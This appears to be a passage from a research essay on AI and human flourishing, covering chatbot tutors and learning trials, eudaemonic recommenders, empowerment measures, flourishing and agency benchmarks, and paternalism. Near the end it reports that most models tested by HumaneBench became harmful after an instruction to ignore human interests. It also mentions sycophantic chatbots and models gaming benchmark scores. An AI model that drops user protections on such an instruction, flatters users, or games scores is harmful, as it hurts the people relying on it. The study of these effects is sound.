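| Ask for a decision once, and accept "I don't know" | Observational, from one trial | Reflective Ambiguity |
| Let people state a goal before giving feedback on it | Randomized; better goals but no more commitment | Internal Origination |
| Offer a check-in on goals people have already chosen | Leon raised accountability; its effect on progress is less certain | None |
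| Show more than one future, and make clear that all are invented | Small randomized trial of intentions | Reflective Ambiguity and Transparency of Mediation |
| Raise at least one serious counterpoint | Untested; the audit shows only that it rarely happened | Self-Continuity and Ethical Flourishing |

The check-in fits the framework least well. When a coach makes people feel accountable, some of their motivation comes from outside them, which partly conflicts with Internal Origination. But users can decide for themselves to ask for check-ins, much as they might set a time limit on an app. Alice could ask a coach in January to check on her every Wednesday and cancel the check-ins whenever she liked.

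The framework's principles describe a general conversational manner, but Nepal and colleagues' audit found that GPT-4o largely ignored instructions of that kind. Adding "preserve ambiguity" to a system prompt may therefore change nothing. Nepal and colleagues recommend rules that someone can check in a transcript, such as no praise in a message that asks for a decision. If a model doesn't challenge people regardless of the prompt, developers could use a second model only to write one counterpoint per session. Newer models may follow instructions about manner better, but developers would still have to read transcripts to find out.

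Before building a coach, designers should also compare it with a plain form. In the career programme, the form cost almost nothing to run and left people slightly more committed. In the Leon trial, the form did about as well as Leon, but more people quit. 53 people abandoned the questionnaire, which required at least 20 minutes, while 31 dropped out of the first session in the other two groups combined.

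## Learning and practising skills with AI

A check-in from a coach may get Alice to sit down with her Spanish on Tuesday, but what she learns depends on how she does the work. Suppose her homework is to write a paragraph about her weekend. She can struggle with it for half an hour, looking up verbs and getting some of them wrong, or a chatbot can write it for her in seconds. If the chatbot writes it, the paragraph will be better than hers, but her own writing won't improve.

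### How help can replace practice

People learn skills largely by trying things slightly beyond their ability, making mistakes and working out what went wrong. A chatbot that supplies the answer removes those steps. It also visibly improves the learner's result, so training the chatbot on learners' ratings would encourage such replies, even though the ratings don't reflect what the learners failed to learn.

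Learners can misjudge which kind of study works. The Stanford review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a trial in which 344 pupils in England, aged 14 and 15, studied two texts. Some took notes, some used a chatbot and some did both. Those who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. Yet the pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

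Help doesn't always replace practice, though. If Alice asks the chatbot why Spanish has two simple past tenses and then writes the paragraph herself, it has only saved her a search through a grammar book. The chatbot's effect on her learning should therefore depend on which part of the work it takes over.

### Pupils and programmers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two kinds of AI help on nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. The students practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only traditional resources, such as the textbook. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

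During practice, GPT Base improved students' results by 48 percent and GPT Tutor by 127 percent. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had AI. Students who used GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss, but they didn't have nearly as large a lead on the exam as in practice. Students' results with AI are therefore a poor measure of what they have learned.

According to PsyPost, GPT Base also made mistakes, which students copied without understanding. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school maths, so copied mistakes probably do less harm now, but students who copy correct answers still skip the practice.

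In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied adults learning something new for work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if asked. Nobody could use AI in the quiz that followed, which covered concepts, reading code and finding errors. The researchers left out questions on writing code because syntax errors are easy to fix with a web search or a chatbot.

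The chatbot group averaged about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and the gap was widest on finding errors. The group also wasn't significantly faster, and some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions to the chatbot. Programmers without the chatbot ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more.

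Screen recordings showed that people used the chatbot in six ways:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
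| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People in the first and last rows both let the chatbot write their code, but only those in the last row then studied it. This fits the idea that the kind of help matters, but the groups are tiny and people chose their own methods, so the more curious programmers may have asked more questions. The overall difference between people with and without the chatbot is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the chatbot at random. But they told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which may have encouraged people to delegate. They also gave the quiz straight afterwards, so it didn't measure how much people remembered a month later.

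Other experiments have found both harm and benefit. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI improved people's immediate performance but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. But in an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 American undergraduates, access to AI raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The students who gained most had asked the AI to explain things. Those who had it draft their essays produced better ones, but lost that advantage when they wrote without it.

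### Three tutoring trials

Tutoring systems are meant to keep students practising. Three trials published in 2026 tested such systems in ordinary classes, with very different results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* reports on maths lessons in Sierra Leone that used Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of the Gemini chatbot. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy, a website for practising school subjects, together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied a tutor attached to university courses.

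| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US public university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
| Use of the tutor | Teachers planned and led lessons around it | Pupils could consult it during daily practice sessions | Students had access to it as part of a course |
| Comparison | Ordinary maths lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | The same courses without the tutor |
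| Measure | Tests by an outside organization | The school district's maths test | Final grades |
| Effect (standard deviations) | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year | −0.37 |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49. The university figure comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses, the loss was 0.29 standard deviations and was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

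One possible reason for the spread is who decided when pupils used the tutor. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the aims of each lesson, wrote the opening questions, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs and then led a class discussion. About 69 percent of pupils used it for at least 12 hours over eight weeks. In Tennessee, pupils could open the tutor with a click but had to ask for help, and the typical pupil did so in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of pupils' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were about the same as Khan Academy produces without AI, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the tutor works when pupils use it.

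AI's teaching ability is probably not the main obstacle. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way". Alice was keen in January but often tired by March.

Getting people to use a tutor is hard. In two trials described in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the elementary school pupils who were supposed to use an AI reading tutor on their own never opened it. Having an adult sit with pupils to keep them engaged raised use by only one to four minutes a week, and Oreopoulos and Low report that it didn't raise achievement. The teachers in Sierra Leone built the lesson around the tutor instead of only supervising its use.

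The studies also differ in what the tutor displaced. At the American university, students with the tutor participated much less in their courses' online system, by 0.90 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have reduced students' engagement with existing learning activities. Part of the drop might only reflect studying elsewhere, but their grades fell too. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, an AI tutor may also have had more to add.

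University students can benefit from AI when instructors decide how to use it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations on assessments that students couldn't complete with AI, typically supervised exams on paper. This result and the one from Sierra Leone make the teacher's role the most plausible explanation for why results vary between trials. But the trials also differ in country, age, subject and measure, so comparing them can't prove this.

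The Sierra Leone trial also can't show how much Gemini contributed, because the pupils who used it also got devices, pair work and newly structured lessons, while the comparison classes continued as before. Google, which was testing its own product, says the teachers' contribution was as essential as the technology.

The benefits were also unequal. In Sierra Leone, pupils gained 0.195 more for each extra standard deviation of maths skill they had at the start. If that relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 and a pupil one below gained about 0.06. At the American university, the estimated losses were larger for students who were the first in their family to attend. In these two trials, the people who struggle with a skill, and so most need a tutor, seem to have done worst with one.

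### How little causal evidence there is

Research on AI in education is growing quickly, but most of it can't show how AI affects learning. Walker and colleagues used a database of 1,686 papers, covering research up to June 2026, and only 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. In the latest round, they considered 868 new papers, of which 201 were experiments or used a comparable method and 32 met the standard. Only five of those 32 tested AI for students in American schools, and many of the others involved university students.

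Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it does the work for them, although neither use helps consistently. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Schwartz (2026) wrote that almost all of the uses in their review came with caveats. The studies followed students for too short a time to show whether any gains last. This is a serious gap for a life plan like Alice's, since she wants to speak Spanish for decades.

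Summaries of this research can make it look more settled than it is. In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, Barshay (2026) reports on an audit of papers that combine the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 reached a positive conclusion, but the audit found serious flaws in the research.

### Designs that protect practice

The most common way to stop an AI tutor from doing the student's work is to have it give hints before answers, as GPT Tutor and Khanmigo do. In Sierra Leone, 76 percent of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and 2 percent contained direct solutions. Bastani and colleagues' trial is the best evidence for giving hints first. But in a trial by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the right answer and an explanation scored higher on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. The group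 that got hints first reported feeling more independent and making more mental effort.

Walker and colleagues point out that GPT Tutor's guidance came from teachers and withheld answers, whereas in Cao and colleagues' trial an AI wrote the hints and eventually revealed the answers. Another possible reason is that Cao and colleagues' students received the answers as feedback on their own work. If Alice has already written her paragraph, a full correction shows her what she got wrong, but seeing the same text before she began would replace her practice.

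This suggests requiring learners to attempt a problem before using AI, but the experiments don't clearly support that rule either. Singh and colleagues asked 97 graduate students to write hints for fixing faulty code. Some could consult an AI at any time, and others only after submitting a hint of their own. Waiting improved the hints they wrote but made no significant difference on a later test. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students had 25 minutes to study economics. Both groups with an AI tutor did better than those with only a textbook, but students who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who had to read alone for the first ten minutes. This is a weaker test of the rule because those students had to read first, not attempt a problem.

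A tutor could also fade its help as the student improves. It might show Alice a complete paragraph, then one with the verbs missing, then only the opening sentence, and finally nothing. Walker and colleagues describe no trial of this design. The closest experiment, by Rotter and colleagues, involved 105 students in Spain. An algorithm decided whether and when some of them could use a chatbot. These students scored higher than students with unlimited access, but not significantly higher than students with no chatbot. Fading is a reasonable idea, but it still needs to be tested directly.

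Another option is to make pupils show they have learned something before they move on. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) tested this with more than 6,000 middle school pupils. Some had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Adding an AI tutor improved results on one practised question a week later, but only for pupils under this rule, and it didn't improve their results on the test as a whole. The AI also slowed pupils down, so they attempted fewer questions.

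Teacher-led use has the best results so far, but researchers have tested its components only in combination. It also depends on teachers continuing to teach. When researchers gave 193 teachers in Turkey a chatbot for planning and other tasks, the teachers mostly used it to produce materials that they barely revised. Their students became less motivated, and the students of weaker teachers scored lower on exams.

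On Sunday, Alice could ask a chatbot to correct her Spanish but never write it for her. On Tuesday evening, with no teacher beside her, she could still easily open another chatbot and have it do the writing. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of participants used AI even though the researchers had warned them not to.

### When losing a skill matters

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study might reasonably ask whether they needed to learn Trio at all. Many people stopped doing long division by hand once they had calculators, and few regret it.

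Under Sharma and colleagues' test, losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values. Most people don't need long division for any of this, but they do need to be able to weigh evidence.

The test protects more skills than it may seem to. A programmer responsible for AI-written code has to find the errors in it, or she won't know what the code does. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in this skill. The test also protects skills that people value for their own sake. A translation app could let Alice chat with people in Madrid, but it couldn't satisfy her wish to speak Spanish herself.

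A skill that its owner no longer needs or cares about is a harder case. Suppose Alice's brother was a good cook, but now a machine makes all his meals. He understands his situation, likes his life and hardly thinks about cooking. By Sharma and colleagues' test, he isn't disempowered. But for Mill, who held that well-developed faculties are part of living well, he could be worse off even if his meals have improved. The two views don't strictly contradict each other, because Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment, not a good life, but they raise different concerns for designers.

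The narrower view is more practical. Nobody can keep up every skill, and a rule that treated each loss as a harm would imply that washing machines harm people. If the brother uses the time he saves to learn the guitar, he still uses his abilities, just different ones. Rawls's Aristotelian Principle, that people generally enjoy using well-developed abilities, gives him a reason to be good at something, but not necessarily at cooking.

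However, the narrower view takes a person's values as they are, and people come to value many activities only after becoming fairly good at them. The brother knows what he gave up, but a teenager who has had a chatbot write every essay may sincerely say she doesn't care about writing without having done enough of it to find out. The broader view is more convincing in her case, and it gives schools a reason to protect practice in basic skills such as writing, even when a pupil sees no use for them.

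Whether an adult like Alice should let a chatbot do a task depends mostly on why she is doing it. If she needs to email a landlord in Madrid about a broken boiler, she can let the chatbot write the message, but if the email is her homework, she should write it herself first.

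## Systems designed to promote flourishing, and the objection of paternalism

Tutors and coaches help with one skill or a few goals. In *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2*, Rodriguez and Watkins (2009) wanted recommenders to help with a person's whole life. They called these "eudaemonic systems", after the Greek word for flourishing, which means living a life that goes well as a whole and isn't just pleasant. These systems would match people with the jobs, friends, books, courses and places that suit their nature.

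### A well-computed path

Rodriguez and Watkins drew on the American philosopher David Norton's ethics of self-realization. Norton held that every person has all the virtues as potentials and develops morally by finding the conditions in which those virtues appear. He considered choosing a career, a friend or a book a moral choice because it affects one's character. Rodriguez and Watkins concluded that recommenders already influence moral development, so designers should deliberately build them to support it.

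In 2009 most recommenders covered only one kind of item, so a film site couldn't suggest a novel. One proposal was to combine the Web of Data, a public network of linked data sets on subjects from music to medicine, with records of how each person's well-being changed after a new job, book or friendship.

Their most radical idea was a system that meets needs before people feel them. They called it "pre-conate", from "conation", a word for goals, plans and desires. They read Thomas Hobbes as saying that these get in the way of contentment. The system would look for signs of coming discontent and suggest a remedy before the person noticed anything wrong. The perfect life would be "a well-computed path", and people would have to trust that the algorithm's choices were best.

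Suppose such a system predicts in December that Alice will be restless by spring. It finds her a flatmate from Madrid, a job with Spanish customers and a choir, and she accepts each suggestion because it sounds pleasant. Two years later she speaks Spanish, sings well, has good friends and has never wondered what to do with her life. Whether she has lived well depends on what a good life is. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, group the main theories into four families:

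| Theory | What a good life consists of | Alice on the computed path |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic | Pleasure, satisfaction and little suffering | Lives very well |
| Conative | Fulfilled desires, including second-order ones | Unclear, because the system acts before she has the desires |
| Objective list | Goods such as friendship, achievement and autonomy, whether or not she wants them | Has most of them, but little autonomy |
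| Perfectionist | Excellent use of human capacities, such as practical wisdom | Has skills, but little practice in judgment |

Friends also steer people towards jobs and flatmates, and few people think a career is worse because a friend suggested it. But a friend can explain what problem the suggestion is meant to solve, and Alice can disagree. The pre-conate system succeeds only if Alice never notices the problem, so she has nothing to check its advice against.

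The idea also fits badly with Norton's ethics. If choosing a career is a moral choice because it forms character, someone who never really chooses one misses part of that formation. And if plans get in the way of contentment, the system has no reason to help Alice with hers. A milder version would avoid these problems by waiting until Alice said she was restless, then suggesting the flatmate and explaining why.

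### What current proposals would change

Laukkonen and colleagues work at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though they write in their own names. They compare AI safety research to twentieth-century psychology, which learned a lot about illness but much less about living well. By "positive alignment" they mean building AI that stays safe and also actively supports flourishing, while users keep control of what flourishing means for them. Developers would change several things:

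- **Training data.** They would add good examples, such as ethical thought from many cultures, as well as removing toxic text.
- **Rewards.** They would train models on long-running interactions, so that a model learns when to resist a passing wish that conflicts with the user's stated long-term goals.
- **Memory.** A model would store a user's lasting projects separately from impulsive requests and give the projects priority.
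- **Tests.** Researchers would follow users over time. They would count help as successful if the user finished the task and also became better able to do it alone.

If Alice told such a model in January that she wanted to learn Spanish, and in March asked it to write all of her Spanish homework, it might offer to correct her own attempt instead. The paper sets out a research agenda, and no experiment yet shows that a model trained this way improves anyone's life. It also suggests that training towards good behaviour could reduce faults such as sycophancy without developers having to fix each one. It cites the success of positive psychology in reducing psychiatric symptoms, but that is weak evidence about language models.

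VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, start from a questionnaire that Harvard's Human Flourishing Program has used in many countries. The questionnaire has two questions on each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. They want developers to consider how each product might affect these domains before building it, and researchers to measure the effects, ideally in randomized trials.

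They also propose that a chatbot asked about the meaning of life should suggest talking to a friend, teacher or priest as well, and that an app should ask users after a set time whether they would be better off doing something else. In *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?*, VanderWeele adds that users should be regularly reminded that the chatbot isn't human and may be wrong.

Both publications call for developers to stop making relational chatbots, which simulate friends and partners, on the grounds that such chatbots take time from real relationships and create unrealistic expectations of other people. This is plausible, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that people were slightly less satisfied with real social contact after three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot. But a small effect over three weeks doesn't establish lasting damage, and it is weak support for ending a whole kind of product.

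The six domains also leave out autonomy. Other scales include it, such as the psychologist Carol Ryff's, which VanderWeele and Teubner mention. Alice on the computed path could answer all twelve questions positively, so a trial that used only this questionnaire might find nothing wrong with the pre-conate system.

Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, argues that building ethical principles into algorithms is necessary but not enough. Paolo Benanti, an adviser to the Vatican on AI, calls this approach "algorethics". Machidon considers it inadequate because recommenders reduce a person to measurable behaviour, cultures understand principles such as fairness differently, and platforms are unlikely to adopt features that lower engagement. Machidon therefore wants lawmakers to require more varied recommendations, more user control and protections for minors. Machidon also recommends that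 researchers from several disciplines develop ways to test these systems, and that schools teach children about them, much as many already teach bicycle safety.

The point about engagement is the most convincing, since even in simulation Carroll and colleagues' penalty for changing users' preferences reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30 percent. The point about reducing people to data applies even more strongly to eudaemonic systems, which would need a far more detailed profile of Alice than any film site has. Compulsory variety could also hinder her in a month when she wanted only Spanish.

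### Counting a person's options

A designer could try to avoid choosing a theory of the good life by aiming at what people are able to do. One such aim is empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues defined in 2005 as the most that a person's actions can influence what happens next:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the person's action and S′ is the outcome, meaning the state of the world that follows. I is their mutual information in bits, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the person could choose each action. If every action reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes, so four outcomes give 2 bits and eight give 3.

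Suppose Alice can either join an online Spanish class or watch videos. If both options work, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If the connection to the class fails half the time and leaves her with the videos, she has about 0.32 bits. An assistant that maximized her empowerment would repair the connection without needing to know whether she likes Spanish.

This is the appeal of the approach in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). The assistant learns which future states the person's current action seems to be leading to, and acts to increase the person's influence over reaching them. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a similar objective to language models. The assistant completes the obvious parts of a task and leaves the rest to the person. That suits someone filling in a form better than a language learner like Alice, who may need to practise the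 obvious verb endings.

One of several flaws in empowerment as a measure is that it ignores temptation, the main way feeds pull people away from their plans. Suppose the connection works, but a tempting feed keeps Alice from joining the class half the time. By the standard calculation she still has 1 bit of empowerment, because she could join if she chose to. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) lists this neglect of people's limited rationality as a gap in earlier work, which also ignored whether people reach their goals.

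Commitments are also a problem for an assistant that counts Alice's options. A choir that rehearses every Tuesday leaves her with fewer options on Tuesdays, so an assistant that looked only a week ahead would advise against joining. Looking further ahead would help when a commitment opens up options later, as learning Spanish does, but some people sensibly accept fewer options permanently. The count also depends on which outcomes the designer treats as different. If the designer counts twenty nightclubs as twenty outcomes and speaking Spanish as one, the assistant would favor access to the nightclubs over learning Spanish.

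Helping one person can also take options away from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the assistant instead maximized the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment, the bystander's rose in 52 percent of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the others. Across all the layouts, the bystander achieved more of its goals, but the user achieved less. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes adding up people's power in a way that is fair between them and over time, which requires deciding what is fair.

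Capability measures are less abstract. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge how well people's lives are going partly by what they are really able to do and be, which they call capabilities. Laukkonen and colleagues would similarly track whether AI users gain skills, resilience and autonomy. Because that takes years, they suggest early signs such as whether a user feels more competent and more in charge. Such feelings can be misleading, as with the pupils in England who preferred the chatbot but learned more from taking notes. Testing people without AI, as Bastani and colleagues did with students in Turkey, measures a capability directly, but someone still has to choose which capabilities to test.

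### Scoring models on flourishing and agency

Developers tend to work on what they can measure, so several groups have built benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. The Flourishing AI Benchmark comes from Gloo, a technology company whose audience includes churches. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which tested 28 models on 1,229 questions covering Harvard's six domains and an added seventh, faith. VanderWeele himself had treated religious community as a path to flourishing, not a component of it.

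Other AI models judge the free-text answers, and the overall score is a geometric mean of the scores for the seven dimensions:

score = (d₁ × d₂ × … × d₇)^(1/7)

This scoring method penalizes imbalance. A model with 90 in six dimensions and 10 in the seventh would score about 66, while its ordinary average would be 79. The best model in 2025 scored 72, below the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary".

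That version measured less than its name suggests. More than three-quarters of the questions had fixed answers, and many came from standard knowledge tests. A model could earn points for health by knowing anatomy, which is little evidence that talking to it would make anyone healthier.

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) cut the set to 807 questions and made more of them open-ended. They scored 20 models twice, once by a general account of flourishing and once by a Christian one. The average score fell from 78 under the general account to 61 under the Christian one, and every model lost at least 10 points. The faith score fell from 79 to 48, but the health score fell only from 80 to 75.

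Skytland and colleagues give the example of a person with a successful career who feels empty and asks how to find purpose. A typical model suggests reflecting on what matters to them and trying things out. This answer scores well on the general account of flourishing but loses points on the Christian one because it treats purpose as a personal preference rather than a calling from God. The advice may still be good, since the questioner hasn't mentioned a religion and a model has good reason not to assume one. But the difference shows that a flourishing score depends heavily on whose idea of flourishing the judges use, and Skytland and colleagues argue that the general account isn't neutral either.

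Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), published in June, covers 36 models. Gloo reports that none scored above 78 on the Christian version, and that the averages were 50 for faith, 59 for meaning and 61 for character. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 models fell the least when the judges switched to the Christian version.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested something closer to autonomy. They define agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future through one's actions, and chose six model behaviours that should support it. They gave 25 models 500 simulated messages for each behaviour, and used OpenAI's o3 to score the replies.

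| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual value and acting on it | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
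| Encourage learning | Guiding a learner without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to act as the user's partner or personal adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation, where they scored 25.1 percent and Meta's scored 56.2 percent. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 percent on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current models.

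To check the AI judge's marking, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people judge 900 of the replies. The AI judge agreed with the people's average verdict more closely (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) than individual people agreed with the average of the others (0.32). This supports using the AI judge, but it also shows how much people disagree about what counts as supporting agency.

The value manipulation test is the most doubtful. To keep politics and safety rules out of it, the test uses simulated users with strange values, such as a love of palindromes, that conflict with an ordinary benefit such as money. A model loses points for steering the user towards the benefit. But a good friend might also ask, without being manipulative, whether someone really wants to turn down a better job because its name isn't a palindrome.

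The two benchmarks could score the same reply differently. Suppose Alice asks whether to quit her job and move to Madrid. A reply that leaves the decision to her without answering could do well on *HumanAgencyBench*, but it would get the minimum score under the original flourishing rubric, the same as a harmful reply.

HumaneBench, made by the company Building Humane Technology, tests how easily a model stops protecting users. It has 800 prompts on subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*. ForkLog reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably by default, but 67 percent became harmful after a simple instruction to ignore human interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 stayed prosocial when given that instruction. The results are useful for judging the risk from companies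 that build apps on these models, since those companies write such instructions. They are less informative about the effect of an ordinary conversation.

None of these benchmarks tracks real users over time. They score replies, usually one at a time, and a reply that looks supportive to a judge may have done nothing for the user a month later. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use their scores as targets. A model trained to ask clarifying questions, for instance, could learn to ask them when they aren't needed.

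### The objection of paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with people's choices for their own good. The objection to systems that promote flourishing can be set out in four premises:

1. Whoever builds such a system must choose a theory of the good life, or a measure that assumes one.
2. Reasonable people disagree about which theory is right.
3. A system that moves people towards one theory's idea of their good is steering them, even if its designers mean well.
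4. It is pro tanto wrong to steer adults towards an idea of the good that they haven't accepted.

Such systems therefore wrong at least some of the people they are meant to help.

The benchmark results support the first two premises, because the same models did much worse when the judges adopted a different account of the good life. The choice of an account is most obvious in what Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward, where a designer scores everyone by one set of preferences the designer considers correct. Laukkonen and colleagues also accept that people disagree about the good life, noting that some cultures reject even individual agency and free thought.

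For the other two premises, suppose a woman has decided to spend a year alone writing a novel. A system trained on the six domains detects that her relationships are declining and keeps suggesting dinners. She may be happier with company, but she has already weighed that, and the suggestions work against her commitment. By Graff's standard, they put her autonomy at risk just as a party clip would.

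Engagement-based feeds also steer people, and they do it for the company's goals instead of users' own good, so the paternalism objection is no reason to prefer them. But designers who claim to know what is good for people create another danger, because they can treat Alice's rejection of their system's advice as one more sign that she needs help. Nobody would draw that conclusion if she ignored a concert advertisement.

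Laukkonen and colleagues compare a good AI system to a doctor or lawyer, whom people consult for better judgment than their own while still making the final choice themselves. Patients choose to see a doctor and describe what is bothering them. The comparison therefore works for a system that Alice has asked for help, but not for the pre-conate system, which acts before she has asked or complained.

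### Letting users set the aims

The most direct reply is to let users choose what the system promotes. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which a person authorizes a system to align her actions with her own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. The fourth premise doesn't apply to consented guidance. If the novelist tells the system she wants a solitary year, it should stop suggesting dinners.

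This works well for adults with settled aims. It works less well for people like Hill's deferential wife, whose stated aims may come from the influence we are worried about, and for teenagers who don't have aims yet. It also leaves open what to do when a person's wishes conflict. In January Alice authorizes the system to resist her when she wants to skip a lesson, and in March she tells it to stop. If the system always obeys the latest instruction, the authorization means little, but if it never does, she can't change her mind. As a compromise, the system could wait a day before accepting her new instruction, which is long enough for a bad evening to pass.

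### Protecting abilities

Another reply is that systems should protect the abilities people need to run their own lives and leave the results to them. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* describes autonomy as a capacity that grows with practice and distinguishes four things a technology can do. It can augment a person's judgment, configure the choices in front of them, simulate their judgment by proposing answers, or replace it by acting for them. Replacement poses the greatest risk to autonomy, because people who no longer make decisions lose practice in making them. Pilots who use an autopilot, for example, still need to keep their ability to fly.

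By this test, a system could show Alice three Spanish courses and explain how they differ, but it shouldn't enrol her before she has thought about it. The reply requires agreement only about a few general abilities that are useful in very different lives, such as weighing evidence and revising a plan.

Self-direction isn't a neutral ideal, though. The Christian judges marked models down for telling people to work out their own purpose, so they would probably find it one-sided. Still, a person who believes she has a calling also needs to understand it, choose to follow it and recognize when someone is exploiting her faith. Protecting these abilities is more neutral than promoting one account of purpose.

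### Keeping many competing systems

The remaining reply is to accept that every system has some idea of the good and to try to stop any one idea from dominating. Laukkonen and colleagues propose separating a model's raw abilities from the values added on top. Companies would train adaptable base models, and other organizations would compete to supply the values. In one of their examples, a parent buys a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Communities could write their own rules for the AI systems they use and switch providers if they disliked the result. Independent auditors would check whether a package followed its stated values. They contrast this proposal with China, where the law requires generative AI and recommenders to follow values set by the Communist Party.

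Competition protects people only if they can judge what they are choosing and can leave easily. It may also reward sycophancy. More than half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose to stay with the sycophantic chatbot, so a provider whose chatbot challenged users might lose them. Competition protects children less, because their parents choose for them. The homeschooling package could narrow a child's future as much as the Amish schooling that Feinberg discussed.

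Many adults would never choose a provider, just as few people adjust their feeds, so someone has to set a default for them. The case for protecting people's abilities is strongest for these defaults. A default that corrects false claims, explains its suggestions and leaves big decisions to the user assumes much less about the good life than one that promotes marriage, prayer or a career. It also leaves people better able to replace it.
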